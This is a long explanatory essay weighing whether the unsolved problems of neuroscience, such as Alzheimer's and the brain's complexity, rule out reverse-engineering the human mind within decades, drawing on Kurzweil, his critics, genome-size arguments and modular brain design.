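# Do the unsolved problems of neuroscience rule out reverse-engineering the human mind within decades?

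## The argument, the reply, and what "reverse-engineering the mind" means

Reverse-engineering the mind means working out how the brain produces thought well enough to build something that works the same way. Engineers reverse-engineer a product when they take it apart to learn its design. In February 2008 the US National Academy of Engineering applied the idea to the brain and put it on a list of 14 grand challenges for the 21st century; dmodha (2008), in *Reverse-engineer the brain*, copied out the Academy's text. Some people have attached dates to the project. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil how long a functioning artificial brain would take, Kurzweil answered that he had "consistently said 2029". Some neuroscientists were hopeful too. Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the Academy's goal "increasingly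 plausible", which drew a sarcastic answer from the science journalist John Horgan in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*

Horgan also cited Alzheimer's disease in making the objection. Kurzweil had written that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears, because the genome contains its design. Horgan replied in *Singularity Schtick* (Scientific American, 2010) that researchers in neuroscience and genetics had spent a decade or two uncovering ever more complexity, which had thwarted medicine. He wrote that doctors had seen little benefit from the human genome ten years after its first draft, that targeted cancer drugs had failed, and that the search for Alzheimer's treatments had produced "scant results and a long string of busts", quoting the Wall Street Journal. His later Scientific American article, *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, lists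 Alzheimer's among the disorders that "resist explanation and treatment" and quotes the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel as saying that "no one has the foggiest notion" how brains make minds.

Horgan did not number his steps, and people who raise the point in conversation usually do it in a sentence. Spelled out, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists cannot explain Alzheimer's disease.
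2. So they do not understand how the brain produces thought.
3. Building a mind requires that understanding.
4. The understanding will not come within decades.

Conclusion: nobody will reverse-engineer the mind within decades.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. If building a mind requires understanding thought, and that understanding is more than decades away, then no one will build a mind within decades, whatever anyone knows about Alzheimer's. The disease serves as evidence of how little neuroscientists know now, and so of how long it will take them to learn the rest.

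The argument has a weakness in the step from premise 1 to premise 2, which assumes that anyone who understood thought could also explain Alzheimer's. A similar claim runs in the opposite direction. According to Medical Xpress (2013), scientists who cannot explain how a normal brain functions cannot yet explain how Alzheimer's, schizophrenia, autism or epilepsy impairs it. That may be true, but it makes understanding the healthy brain necessary for explaining the disease, whereas the objection needs it to be sufficient. Someone could know how a healthy brain remembers a face and still not know why a protein fragment builds up in old age.

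Doubts about Kurzweil's dates are not enough to support premise 4. In 2010 Kurzweil expected people to understand the brain's basic principles of operation within two decades. The biologist Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the timescale made no difference to him, and that Kurzweil had given no reason for any date beyond a "vague mantra" about exponential growth. That may be fair, but the lack of a reason to expect that understanding by 2030 is not a reason to expect it much later. To argue for a much later date, an objector needs something like the complexity brake, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's claim that each advance in understanding the brain uncovers more complexity and so slows the next.

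The usual reply is that the brain consists of a limited set of parts, repeated many times and fairly independent of one another, so anyone who understands one part and how it joins to others understands most of the design. If so, the brain is simpler than it looks, and the failure to explain one disease is poor evidence of how hard the design would be to learn. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a single algorithm in about 300 million copies of a module of roughly 100 neurons.

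### The parts of the brain and their numbers

A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them on along another fibre, the axon, as electrical pulses called spikes. A spike is about a tenth of a volt in amplitude and lasts about a millisecond. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. Most synapses release a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, which acts on the receiving cell. Synapses form, strengthen, weaken and dissolve all the time, and most neuroscientists think the brain stores much of what it learns in these changes.

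The standard figure for the human brain is about 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion, with 95% confidence. Another group used the same counting method on five elderly women's brains, and its data give 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap. The uncertainty in this basic number doesn't affect any argument about reverse-engineering the mind.

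Synapses are harder to count. The usual figure is about 100 trillion, as in the US National Institutes of Health text that LittleSis' *BRAIN Initiative* reproduces. Researchers estimate such totals. The method in *On human nanoscale synaptome* is to multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halve the product, because each synapse belongs to two cells. By this method, 86 billion neurons would need an average of about 2,300 synapses each to give 100 trillion. Horgan, who noted that a neuron can have as many as 100,000 connections, put the total in the quadrillions, at least ten times the usual figure. As a rough check, *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre of cortex. At that density, 100 trillion synapses would fill about 150 cubic centimetres. A human cortex is about three times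 that size, so the usual figure is more likely too low than too high.

The cortex matters most to the debate, since perception, language and planning all depend heavily on it. It makes up most of the brain's bulk but holds only about 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the total, by the figures in *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. (Kurzweil's 300 million modules of 100 neurons would need 30 billion cortical neurons. The counts in the same review run from about 7 to 32 billion, so his number sits at the very top of the range.)

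Neurons also come in many types, which differ in shape, chemistry, and whether they excite or inhibit the cells they contact. Horgan mentions scores of types in the visual system alone. The mix varies between species. *Of mice and men* puts interneurons, inhibitory cells with short local branches, at 30% of neurons in humans and 12% in mice. This difference matters for attempts to learn the human design from mice.

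Neurons make up only about half of the brain's cells. Most of the other 84 billion or so are glia, which insulate and nourish neurons, clear away waste, and may do more. Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how circuits behave. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists both glia and neuromodulators among the features whose functional importance is still poorly understood. Researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals. So a complete list of neurons and synapses might still leave out something that thought depends on, and nobody can yet tell how much it would miss.

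### Marr's three levels

A parts list, even a complete one, does not explain what the parts accomplish together. The best-known treatment of this problem is by David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, argued that people have to understand an information-processing device at three levels:

- the problem it solves, and why that is the right problem to solve;
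- the algorithm, meaning how the device represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other;
- the physical parts that carry out the steps.

A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil both solve the problem of addition. The calculator works in binary and the child in decimal, so their algorithms differ, and their physical parts have almost nothing in common. We can therefore learn rather little about one level by studying another. Marr thought it hopeless to understand the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that splits a signal into its frequencies, by studying the transistors of the computer running it. He also thought that feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

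The scheme grew out of work on insects. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that he and Werner Reichardt had already separated levels of explanation in a 1976 paper on the fly's visual system. Their account of how a housefly steers towards another fly fits on one line:

R = D(ψ) − r(ψ) · ψ̇

Here R is the visual signal to the fly's steering system, ψ is the direction of the target and ψ̇ is how fast that direction changes. The term D(ψ) keeps the target in the centre of view, and r(ψ), which is nearly constant, sets the response to the target's movement. The equation describes what the fly computes, but not which cells compute it.

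If the levels are as loosely connected as Marr held, there is a second reason to doubt the step from premise 1 to premise 2. Protein build-up and cell death belong to the physical level, whereas explaining how a brain recognises a face or plans a journey involves the levels of problems and algorithms. Ignorance about the protein is therefore only weak evidence of ignorance at those levels, though it is still some evidence. Poggio, who had developed the levels with Marr, wrote thirty years later that it was time to stress the connections between them, and that a theory of vision ought to make predictions at every level down to the biophysics. He also wanted to add learning and evolution to the list, and suggested that knowing how a system learns might be deeper and more useful than knowing the details of what it has learned.

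### Four goals under one name

Kurzweil and his critics were partly arguing about different projects. Kurzweil's two-decade forecast was about the brain's basic principles of operation. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, Myers took "reverse engineer" to mean writing software that simulates all the functions of the human brain. The debate also includes at least two other goals, explaining a disease and building a machine with a mind's abilities by any method that works.

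Explaining a disease means finding its causes and tracing how they lead to the symptoms. This work can progress without a theory of thought. In the early 1990s, researchers identified a genetic mutation associated with Alzheimer's, as the neuroscientist Nicole Rust recounted in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette in *Why don't we have cures for Alzheimer's, depression?* The mutation does not fully explain the disease, but researchers found it without knowing how the brain computes anything.

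Most neuroscientists would take "reverse-engineering the mind" to mean understanding how the brain computes, which is what Marr's levels describe. Reichardt and Poggio reached that understanding for one small piece of behaviour, the housefly's pursuit, with an equation that is nowhere near a copy of a fly's brain. It is hard to know what would count as fully understanding the human brain. Most of the dozen neuroscientists in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* suggested that complete understanding may never be possible. One, Julia Harris, could not foresee any point at which "we could say we have understood the brain".

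For this goal, premise 3 (that building a mind requires understanding thought) is true by definition, because the goal is to understand thought. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain?*, the Harvard neuroscientist and computer scientist Cox (2015) reasoned similarly that because nobody yet knows "the software of the brain", scientists have to study its wiring and build computers "that work the same way". Anyone who requires the computers to work the same way as the brain has already accepted premise 3.

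Copying a brain is another matter. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described scanning a particular brain in detail and running a software model of it so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They took the word "emulation" from computer science and distinguished it from simulation. Suppose a system has an internal state x, which changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, and which produces outputs O by a rule g:

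x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and a matching starting state. It emulates the first only if it also produces those outputs by the same internal process, meaning that F is the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. The definition is hard to apply to brains because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

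Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, because a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. They treat accuracy as a separate question, so an inaccurate model can still qualify as an emulation.

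Horgan thinks copying a mind requires understanding it. His article presents cracking the neural code, the unknown rules that turn spikes into perceptions and memories, as a condition of uploading a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom held the opposite view. They hypothesized that an emulator needs a database of the brain's low-level details and the local rules by which its state changes. People could have all of that, they wrote, without learning how the parts produce intelligence. Software emulators of old computers already work this way, running programs that the emulator's author has never read.

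Horgan's best argument comes from the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain while he watches a red bus come down the street. Rose argued that even with a perfect recording, nobody could reconstruct what he felt without knowing his whole life history, including the time a bus nearly ran him over as a child. This is an argument against reading a mind from a recording, but a much weaker one against copying a mind. If the childhood incident changed Rose's synapses, a good enough copy would include those changes whether or not anybody could interpret them.

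The hypothesis is still unproven, and nobody has emulated a mammal's brain. Somebody also has to decide what to scan, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that which biological details a faithful emulation needs is an unresolved and strictly empirical question. So copying a brain probably requires a good deal of knowledge about how its parts behave, but less than premise 3 demands.

The goal of building a machine with a mind's abilities leaves open how the machine works inside. The Academy leaned towards premise 3 here as well. Its challenge text attributed the slow progress of general-purpose AI partly to designers who had paid little attention to real brains. Poggio, however, wrote in 2012 that engineers who know how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can reproduce that ability without understanding which algorithms the machine ends up using. He called this an oversimplification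 but "not completely far off". In the same report he dismissed deep learning networks, the family of methods behind today's language models, as probably a distraction. For this goal premise 3 is a prediction, and it would be refuted if people with no theory of thought built a machine with a mind's abilities.

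## How complex is the brain's design?

Most arguments for premise 4, that the understanding will not come within decades, are about complexity. Some writers think the brain is too complicated for anyone to understand soon, and a few think nobody could ever model it. Kurzweil argues from the size of the genome that the brain's design is fairly small. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a small design can still take a very long time to work out.

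### The complexity brake

The best-known argument for slow progress comes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. Their article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2011, responded to Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" by 2045, when machines would surpass all human abilities. Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough, because somebody would also have to write the software. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reprints, they made the same claim as premise 3, that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity".

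They expect that understanding to come slowly because of the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories to describe it. Closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so understanding its structure is "getting harder as we learn more", as The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them. For example, biologists assumed for years that all the neurons in a brain carried the same genome. According to The Scientist's *Advancing Techniques Reveal the Brain’s Impressive Diversity*, they then found so much genetic and other variation that there may be almost as many unique cell types as neurons.

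Variation among the brain's parts matters to a reverse engineer only if it changes what the brain does. Allen and Greaves also stressed that science moves irregularly, with sudden insights that nobody can schedule and new theories that make researchers rethink what they had thought settled. This is a good argument against Kurzweil's smooth curves, but also against confidence in a late date, since an insight might come early and a new theory can make a field simpler.

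AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's article into steps. Allen and Greaves considered three routes to human-level AI (understanding the brain, duplicating a brain, and creating something equivalent from scratch) and expected slow progress on all three. AI Impacts objected that they gave no comparable measures of progress in either brain science or AI. Without those, a reader cannot tell whether slow progress, with a long way to go, would fail to produce human-level AI by a particular date.

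The neurobiologist David Linden made a similar case with more examples in *The Singularity is Far*. He had spent 28 years studying memory and cognition, and accepted that the tools of biology were improving exponentially, but said that understanding remained on a "stubbornly linear trajectory". Biologists learned useful things from the human genome sequence, such as that humans have fewer genes than expected and regulate them in more complicated ways, but they could not tell from it how a fertilised egg becomes a newborn. Linden thought that most of the bigger discoveries, such as how chemical tags on DNA silence genes, had come slowly from small-scale science. The Allen Brain Atlas, a map showing where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, had produced few "Eureka!" moments.

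Linden is surely right that collecting data is different from gaining insight. The word "linear" is harder to defend because it implies a unit of understanding, which he did not propose.

Still, it is easy to see how exponential tools could produce linear progress. Suppose that the amount of work researchers can do in a year doubles every d years, and that each step in understanding takes c times as much work as the one before. After a while the steps arrive at regular intervals:

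years per step = d × log₂(c)

In Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, the neurologist Steven Novella wrote that for some technologies, each further 1% of improvement seems to be ten times harder than the last, which would make c equal to 10. He meant the figure only as an illustration. If tools doubled in power every two years, each 1% would then take 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 years. In sequencing the genome, the last tenth was about as hard as the first, so c is 1 and faster machines finish the job sooner. Novella thought Kurzweil had picked a favourable example, and that understanding the brain would be more like speech recognition, where accuracy was improving more and more slowly.

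Novella's speech example is weaker now than when he gave it in 2010, because speech recognition improved sharply over the following decade, after engineers switched to deep learning. Diminishing returns from the older method did not show how hard the problem would be with a new one. A new method could bring similar progress in neuroscience, though there is no guarantee that it will.

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asked Linden for the missing numbers. To say that linear progress cannot finish by 2040, Linden must have some idea of how far along the science is and how fast it is moving. Hanson's example was that if neuroscientists were 20% of the way there and covered another 5% each decade, they would need 160 more years. Someone who thought they were 40% of the way there and covering 15% a decade would also be assuming linear progress, but would get 40 years. So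 Linden's claim that progress is linear cannot support premise 4 without a starting point and a speed. Kurzweil had not supplied these either, as Myers complained.

Hanson also asked which goal Linden had in mind. Linden's list of mysteries included consciousness, perception and decision. But Hanson, like Sandberg and Bostrom, held that copying a brain requires only good enough models of its individual cells. Progress towards those models might be faster or slower than progress towards a theory of perception, and a single rate for "understanding the brain" would hide any difference.

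### Whether mathematics can describe a brain

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go much further than Allen or Linden. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they argue that artificial general intelligence, a single system with the full range of human mental abilities, is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument in eight steps, which reduce to these:

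1. The brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, and that requires such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

They call a system complex if averaging its behaviour over space and time loses information and what it does next depends on more than its last step or two. They argue that even an approximate model of such a system will fail, because the model's errors grow exponentially. If they are right, premise 4 is true forever, not just for a few decades.

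William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, replied that the book confuses two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but their evidence supports only the first. They compare their claim to the halting problem, for which mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can determine whether every given computer program will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about brains. They write that the brain is beyond "any existing form of mathematics" and concede that mathematicians will invent new kinds of model, but they dismiss the possibility of a big enough invention on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also points out that a textbook they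 cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic and understandable.

He also replies that the model need not be perfect. People drive cars and hold conversations with very incomplete models of the world. A self-driving car has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it does not need a mathematical proof that it will never have one. Rapaport borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of someone flying a hot-air balloon, who gains nothing from knowing the path of every atom in it.

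Landgrebe and Smith's point about growing errors is a good argument against predicting what a particular person will do next month, but a much weaker one against building a machine that behaves as some person might. A weather model cannot forecast the weather on a given day two months ahead, but the storms it simulates still behave like storms. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard for emulation already allows for this, since it requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

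Landgrebe and Smith also claimed in the book that people could not even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. In July 2023, Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably could respond this way, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. The book is a useful survey of what current mathematics handles badly, but it fails as a proof of impossibility.

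### What the genome can hold

Kurzweil uses the genetic instructions for building a brain to estimate its design information, the amount of information needed to specify how a brain is built before it learns anything. DNA is written in four chemical letters, so each letter takes two bits to specify. The press report that Gizmodo quotes gives Kurzweil's steps in round numbers. The table calculates the first step more exactly and adds, for comparison, the size of a complete list of the brain's connections.

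| What is counted | Working | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3.1 billion letter pairs × 2 bits | 775 megabytes (Kurzweil: about 800) |
| Genome after compression | Kurzweil's estimate | 50 megabytes |
| The brain's share | half, by Kurzweil's estimate | 25 megabytes |
| Target of every synapse | 100 trillion synapses × 36 bits | 450 terabytes |

Kurzweil equated 25 megabytes with about a million lines of code, or 25 characters a line. He was answering people who thought a system comparable to the brain would take trillions of lines.

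The middle steps of Kurzweil's estimate are weak. He said that lossless compression, which keeps every letter recoverable, would shrink the genome sixteenfold because so much of it is repetitive. Programs designed to compress human DNA save about a fifth. He could get near his figure by instead discarding the parts of the genome that do nothing useful, if they make up most of it. Biologists disagree about how much of the genome matters, but if a tenth does, about 78 megabytes remain. Assigning half to the brain is also a rough guess, since many genes work both in the brain and elsewhere. None of this affects the main comparison, which works just as well with the whole uncompressed genome.

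The last row of the table estimates how much space it would take to write down where every synapse leads. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. Multiplying by 100 trillion synapses gives 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes, which is about 580,000 times the size of the genome. If every neuron connected only to cells among its nearest 100,000 neighbours, 17 bits per synapse would be enough, but the list would still take more than 200 terabytes, even without the strength of each synapse. The genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to contain rules for growing them, and the rest must come from learning, chance and the surroundings in which the brain develops.

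The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called this the genomic bottleneck, because evolved information about how to wire a brain must fit in the genome to reach the next generation. The bottleneck hardly constrains small animals. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares humans with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table showing which of the worm's neurons connect to which needs 302², or about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million bits, enough to store the table two thousand times. The paper estimates that the human cortex would need 10¹⁵ bits or more, which is 100,000 to a million times what the human genome can hold.

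Short rules can produce large networks. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, specifies a grid of any size. Cells can also find their partners by matching molecules on their surfaces, and development can repeat the same local circuit many times. But a repeated circuit is not enough to explain what animals know at birth. Zador describes two closely related species of deer mice that dig different kinds of burrow. When researchers gave pups of one species to foster mothers of the other, the pups grew up to dig like their biological parents, so the genome must somehow encode the plan of a burrow despite its limited capacity.

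Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether a small set of rules could specify a network that does something useful as soon as it is built. They used two artificial neural networks, programs made of simple units with adjustable connection strengths, called weights. The larger network performed a task. The smaller one served as its genome: given the labels of any two units in the larger network, it calculated the weight between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle. They were looking for a genome G that makes this sum as low as possible:

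J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

E₀ is the error rate of the newly built network before further training, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets the weight given to genome size relative to accuracy.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network had about 600,000 weights and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A genome 322 times smaller built a network that scored 94% before any training, and one about 1,000 times smaller built a network that scored 79%. When the researchers shuffled the weights, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, so the genome had captured the arrangement of the weights and not just their typical sizes. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a genome 92 times smaller than the network it built gave 76% accuracy before training, against 89% for a fully trained network.

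This shows that a compact genome can hold a specific skill. It does not show how real genomes do it, or that compression on the scale the brain needs is possible. The tasks were easy, and the compression factor of 322 is far below the 100,000 the brain would need. The compressed networks started out better but did not learn any faster, and a genome made for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. The method also skips biological development. *Complex computation from developmental priors*, a 2023 follow-up to Zador's idea, still refers to the "mystery" of how development turns a genome into circuits suited to particular tasks.

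### Myers and Novella on the genome argument

Myers objected that the genome does not contain the brain's design. He described the genome as data and development as the program, in which billions of cells divide, signal and respond to one another and to their surroundings. Each step adds information, he argued, so the size of the genome puts no upper limit on the brain's complexity. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

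Information theory can settle part of this. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. Then, apart from a small constant,

K(newborn brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(starting cell and the laws of chemistry) + K(input from outside) + K(chance events)

Kurzweil counted only the first term, and Myers was right that it does not limit the total. But a reverse engineer doesn't need to know the total. The chance events probably take a great deal of information to record, because they make every neuron, in Myers's phrase, "as unique as a snowflake". Yet a brain shaped by different chance events would have worked too, so nobody has to reproduce them to build a brain of the same kind. The laws of chemistry take little information to state. The processor comparison applies to the term for outside input, since somebody has to write the games separately and add them. Kurzweil had tried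 to exclude that term by restricting his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment.

Novella answered that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, seeing in depth needs input from both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. His view of the genome was closer to Myers's, because input from the body and the world helps to organise the brain's basic systems as well as filling them with memories. He was otherwise more generous to Kurzweil than Myers was. He agreed that computer models of the brain were progressing and expected them to succeed eventually, but declined to guess when.

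This is a serious objection to using 25 megabytes as a measure of the finished brain, but a weaker one to the idea that the brain's design is compact. A child's visual cortex needs visual input to develop, but almost any normal scenery will do. Someone building a machine on the same plan could supply that input with a camera, without working out its contents beforehand. But the builder would need to know what kinds of input the system requires and when, and that knowledge is part of the design.

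A compact design is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a machine with a mind's abilities, because it suggests that a fairly small set of instructions, plus experience, can be enough. It helps little with copying a particular person's brain, because the copy has to include what that person has learned, which is not in the genome.

Myers's remaining objection was about proteins. He picked RHEB, a small protein that is common in the brain. By Kurzweil's reckoning, he said, its gene would shrink to about 12 bytes. But RHEB switches on one group of proteins and has the opposite effect on another, and through them it helps to control how cells multiply. Biologists learned this from experiments and could not have calculated it from the sequence. In 2010 Myers predicted that no computer would be able to take an unknown protein's sequence and derive all its functions by 2020. He was right.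 (He also complained that nobody could yet predict a protein's shape from its sequence, which the AI system AlphaFold has since made routine for many proteins.)

RHEB's many effects make the genome harder to interpret without making it longer. That difficulty is a better objection to Kurzweil's timetable than any argument based on the number of bytes in the genome.

### Short designs that are hard to find

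Biologists have had a nearly complete human genome sequence since 2003, and anyone can now download it. But the shortness of these instructions doesn't make the brain easy to understand, because biologists still lack an account of what the instructions do.

Computer science has many cases of short rules with baffling results. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short starting number into a long sequence that looks random. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16:

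x(next) = (5x + 3) mod 16

A simple pseudorandom number generator multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, and so on. Few people would guess the rule from the numbers, though a mathematician could, because this generator is weak and its odd and even numbers alternate. The generators used in encryption are much harder to work out. A program of a few hundred lines and a secret key of 32 bytes can produce terabytes of output. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and for a good generator nobody knows a way to find the right one that is much better than trying them all. The output therefore has a very short description, but even someone who had every byte of it would have no known practical way to find that description.

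In 1950, Alan Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

Kurzweil's calculation puts an upper limit on how much there is to discover, but it gives almost no indication of how long the discovery will take. The experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues illustrates this on a small scale. They found their compact genomes because they could read every weight in the large network, measure its errors and adjust both networks thousands of times. Neuroscientists can't do any of these things with a human brain.

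The comparison with encryption overstates the difficulty of neuroscience in some ways. Cryptographers design generators to hide the rule, but the brain did not evolve to hide how it works. Turing's challengers could see only the machine's replies, while neuroscientists can look inside the brain, record from its parts, and switch some of them off in animals. The brain also has many visible regularities, including the repeated cortical units that Kurzweil relies on.

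Evolution had no reason to make the brain easy to understand. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran has made this point by citing Francis Crick's remark that evolution is a hacker. A good engineer gives each part one job and keeps the connections between parts few and clear, so that other people can follow the design. A hacker reuses whatever is available, and the result may be short and work well even though every piece depends on every other. If the brain is like that, researchers cannot study one part at a time and expect to combine the findings into an explanation of the whole.

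## Does modular design make the brain tractable?

The usual reply to the objection depends on the brain being modular. A system can be called modular because it consists of many copies of one part, as a diamond consists of carbon atoms. It can also be called modular because interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts, so a researcher can study one part while mostly ignoring the others. The body's organs are roughly modular in this second sense. Kidneys and lungs are very different, but a physiologist can learn most of what a kidney does without studying lungs.

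A system can have repeated parts without having separable ones. The atoms in a diamond are identical, but each bonds tightly to its neighbours. The reply works only if the brain's parts are both repeated and separable, because there may be too many parts to study if they don't repeat, and nobody can understand much about one part alone if it isn't separable from the rest.

### Simon's watchmakers

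Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, gave a general reason to expect separable parts in anything that evolved. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in a single run. If the phone rings, the unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger group, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch. He has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 groups, but when he is interrupted he loses only the group he is working on.

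Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. If each addition succeeds with probability q, then finishing an unbroken run of n parts takes, on average,

E = (1/qⁿ − 1) / (1 − q)

additions, including the wasted ones. For Tempus, q is 0.99 and n is 1,000, which gives about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 additions for each group of ten, or about 1,170 per watch. Tempus therefore does about 1,970 times as much work.

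Simon's own figure was about 4,000. He assumed that Hora adds an average of five parts in every attempt at a group. That is roughly right for interrupted attempts, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts. The error doesn't matter much, because Simon told his readers not to take the number seriously and thought his assumptions probably greatly understated the advantage of working in stages. He concluded that, among possible complex forms, those with stable sub-parts are the ones that have had time to evolve.

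This is a good reason to expect the brain to have parts that were once stable on their own, but a weaker reason to expect those parts to be separable now, because the parable is about assembly. Hora's groups have to hold together until he joins them, but once the watch is running, every gear may depend on every other. Later mutations can also rework a part after it has joined a larger system, until little remains of the old boundary. Neuroscientists also have to discover where the parts begin and end, which Hora already knows.

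Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its subsystems are much stronger than the interactions between them. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. The rooms still differ from each other, but after several days the whole building is at one temperature. In any nearly decomposable system, each subsystem behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

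This could save a researcher a lot of work. If any of 1,000 parts might affect any other, there are 499,500 pairs to check. Hora's arrangement has 45 pairs in each of 111 groups, or 4,995, about a hundredth as many. But to save this work, the researcher has to know the groups already. Simon observed that in most physical and biological systems the things that interact strongly are close together, so people can see the subsystems. He named nerve cells as an exception, because they allow "very specific strong interactions at great distances". So if the brain has separable parts, they need not be compact lumps that an anatomist could see.

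Simon applied the same argument to solving problems. In his example, a safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he needs about 500. Modular design helps reverse engineers in the same way if they can tell that they have understood one part correctly before they understand the others. They often can in the retina, where single types of neuron carry out specific computations. It is less clear that they can in the cortex.

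### The search for a repeated circuit

In the mid-1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons stacked between the surface of the cortex and the bottom responded to the same kind of stimulus. When he moved the electrode sideways, the responses changed abruptly about every half millimetre. He called these vertical groups columns. According to *The life of the cortical column*, physiologists later applied the idea to many sensory areas and some "higher" ones, until the column came to look like an "elementary unit of organization" for the whole cortex. *Columnar connectome*, which still defends this view, puts tens of thousands of neurons in each column.

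Cortical uniformity is the claim that every column performs the same computation, so seeing, hearing and planning differ mainly in the input the columns receive. In Kurzweil's version, each of 300 million modules recognises a pattern, such as a letter, and passes the result to modules that recognise more abstract patterns, such as words. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later founded the research company Numenta, proposed a different version in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). In his version, the cortex has about 150,000 columns, and each learns models of whole objects by tracking where on the object each sensation comes from. Something like a vote then combines the columns' results to identify the object.

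Kurzweil's modules outnumber Hawkins's columns by about 2,000 to one and have a different function. So people who agree that the cortex repeats one circuit can still disagree about how big the circuit is and what it computes. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, complained that after forty years there was still no consensus on what the shared computation might be.

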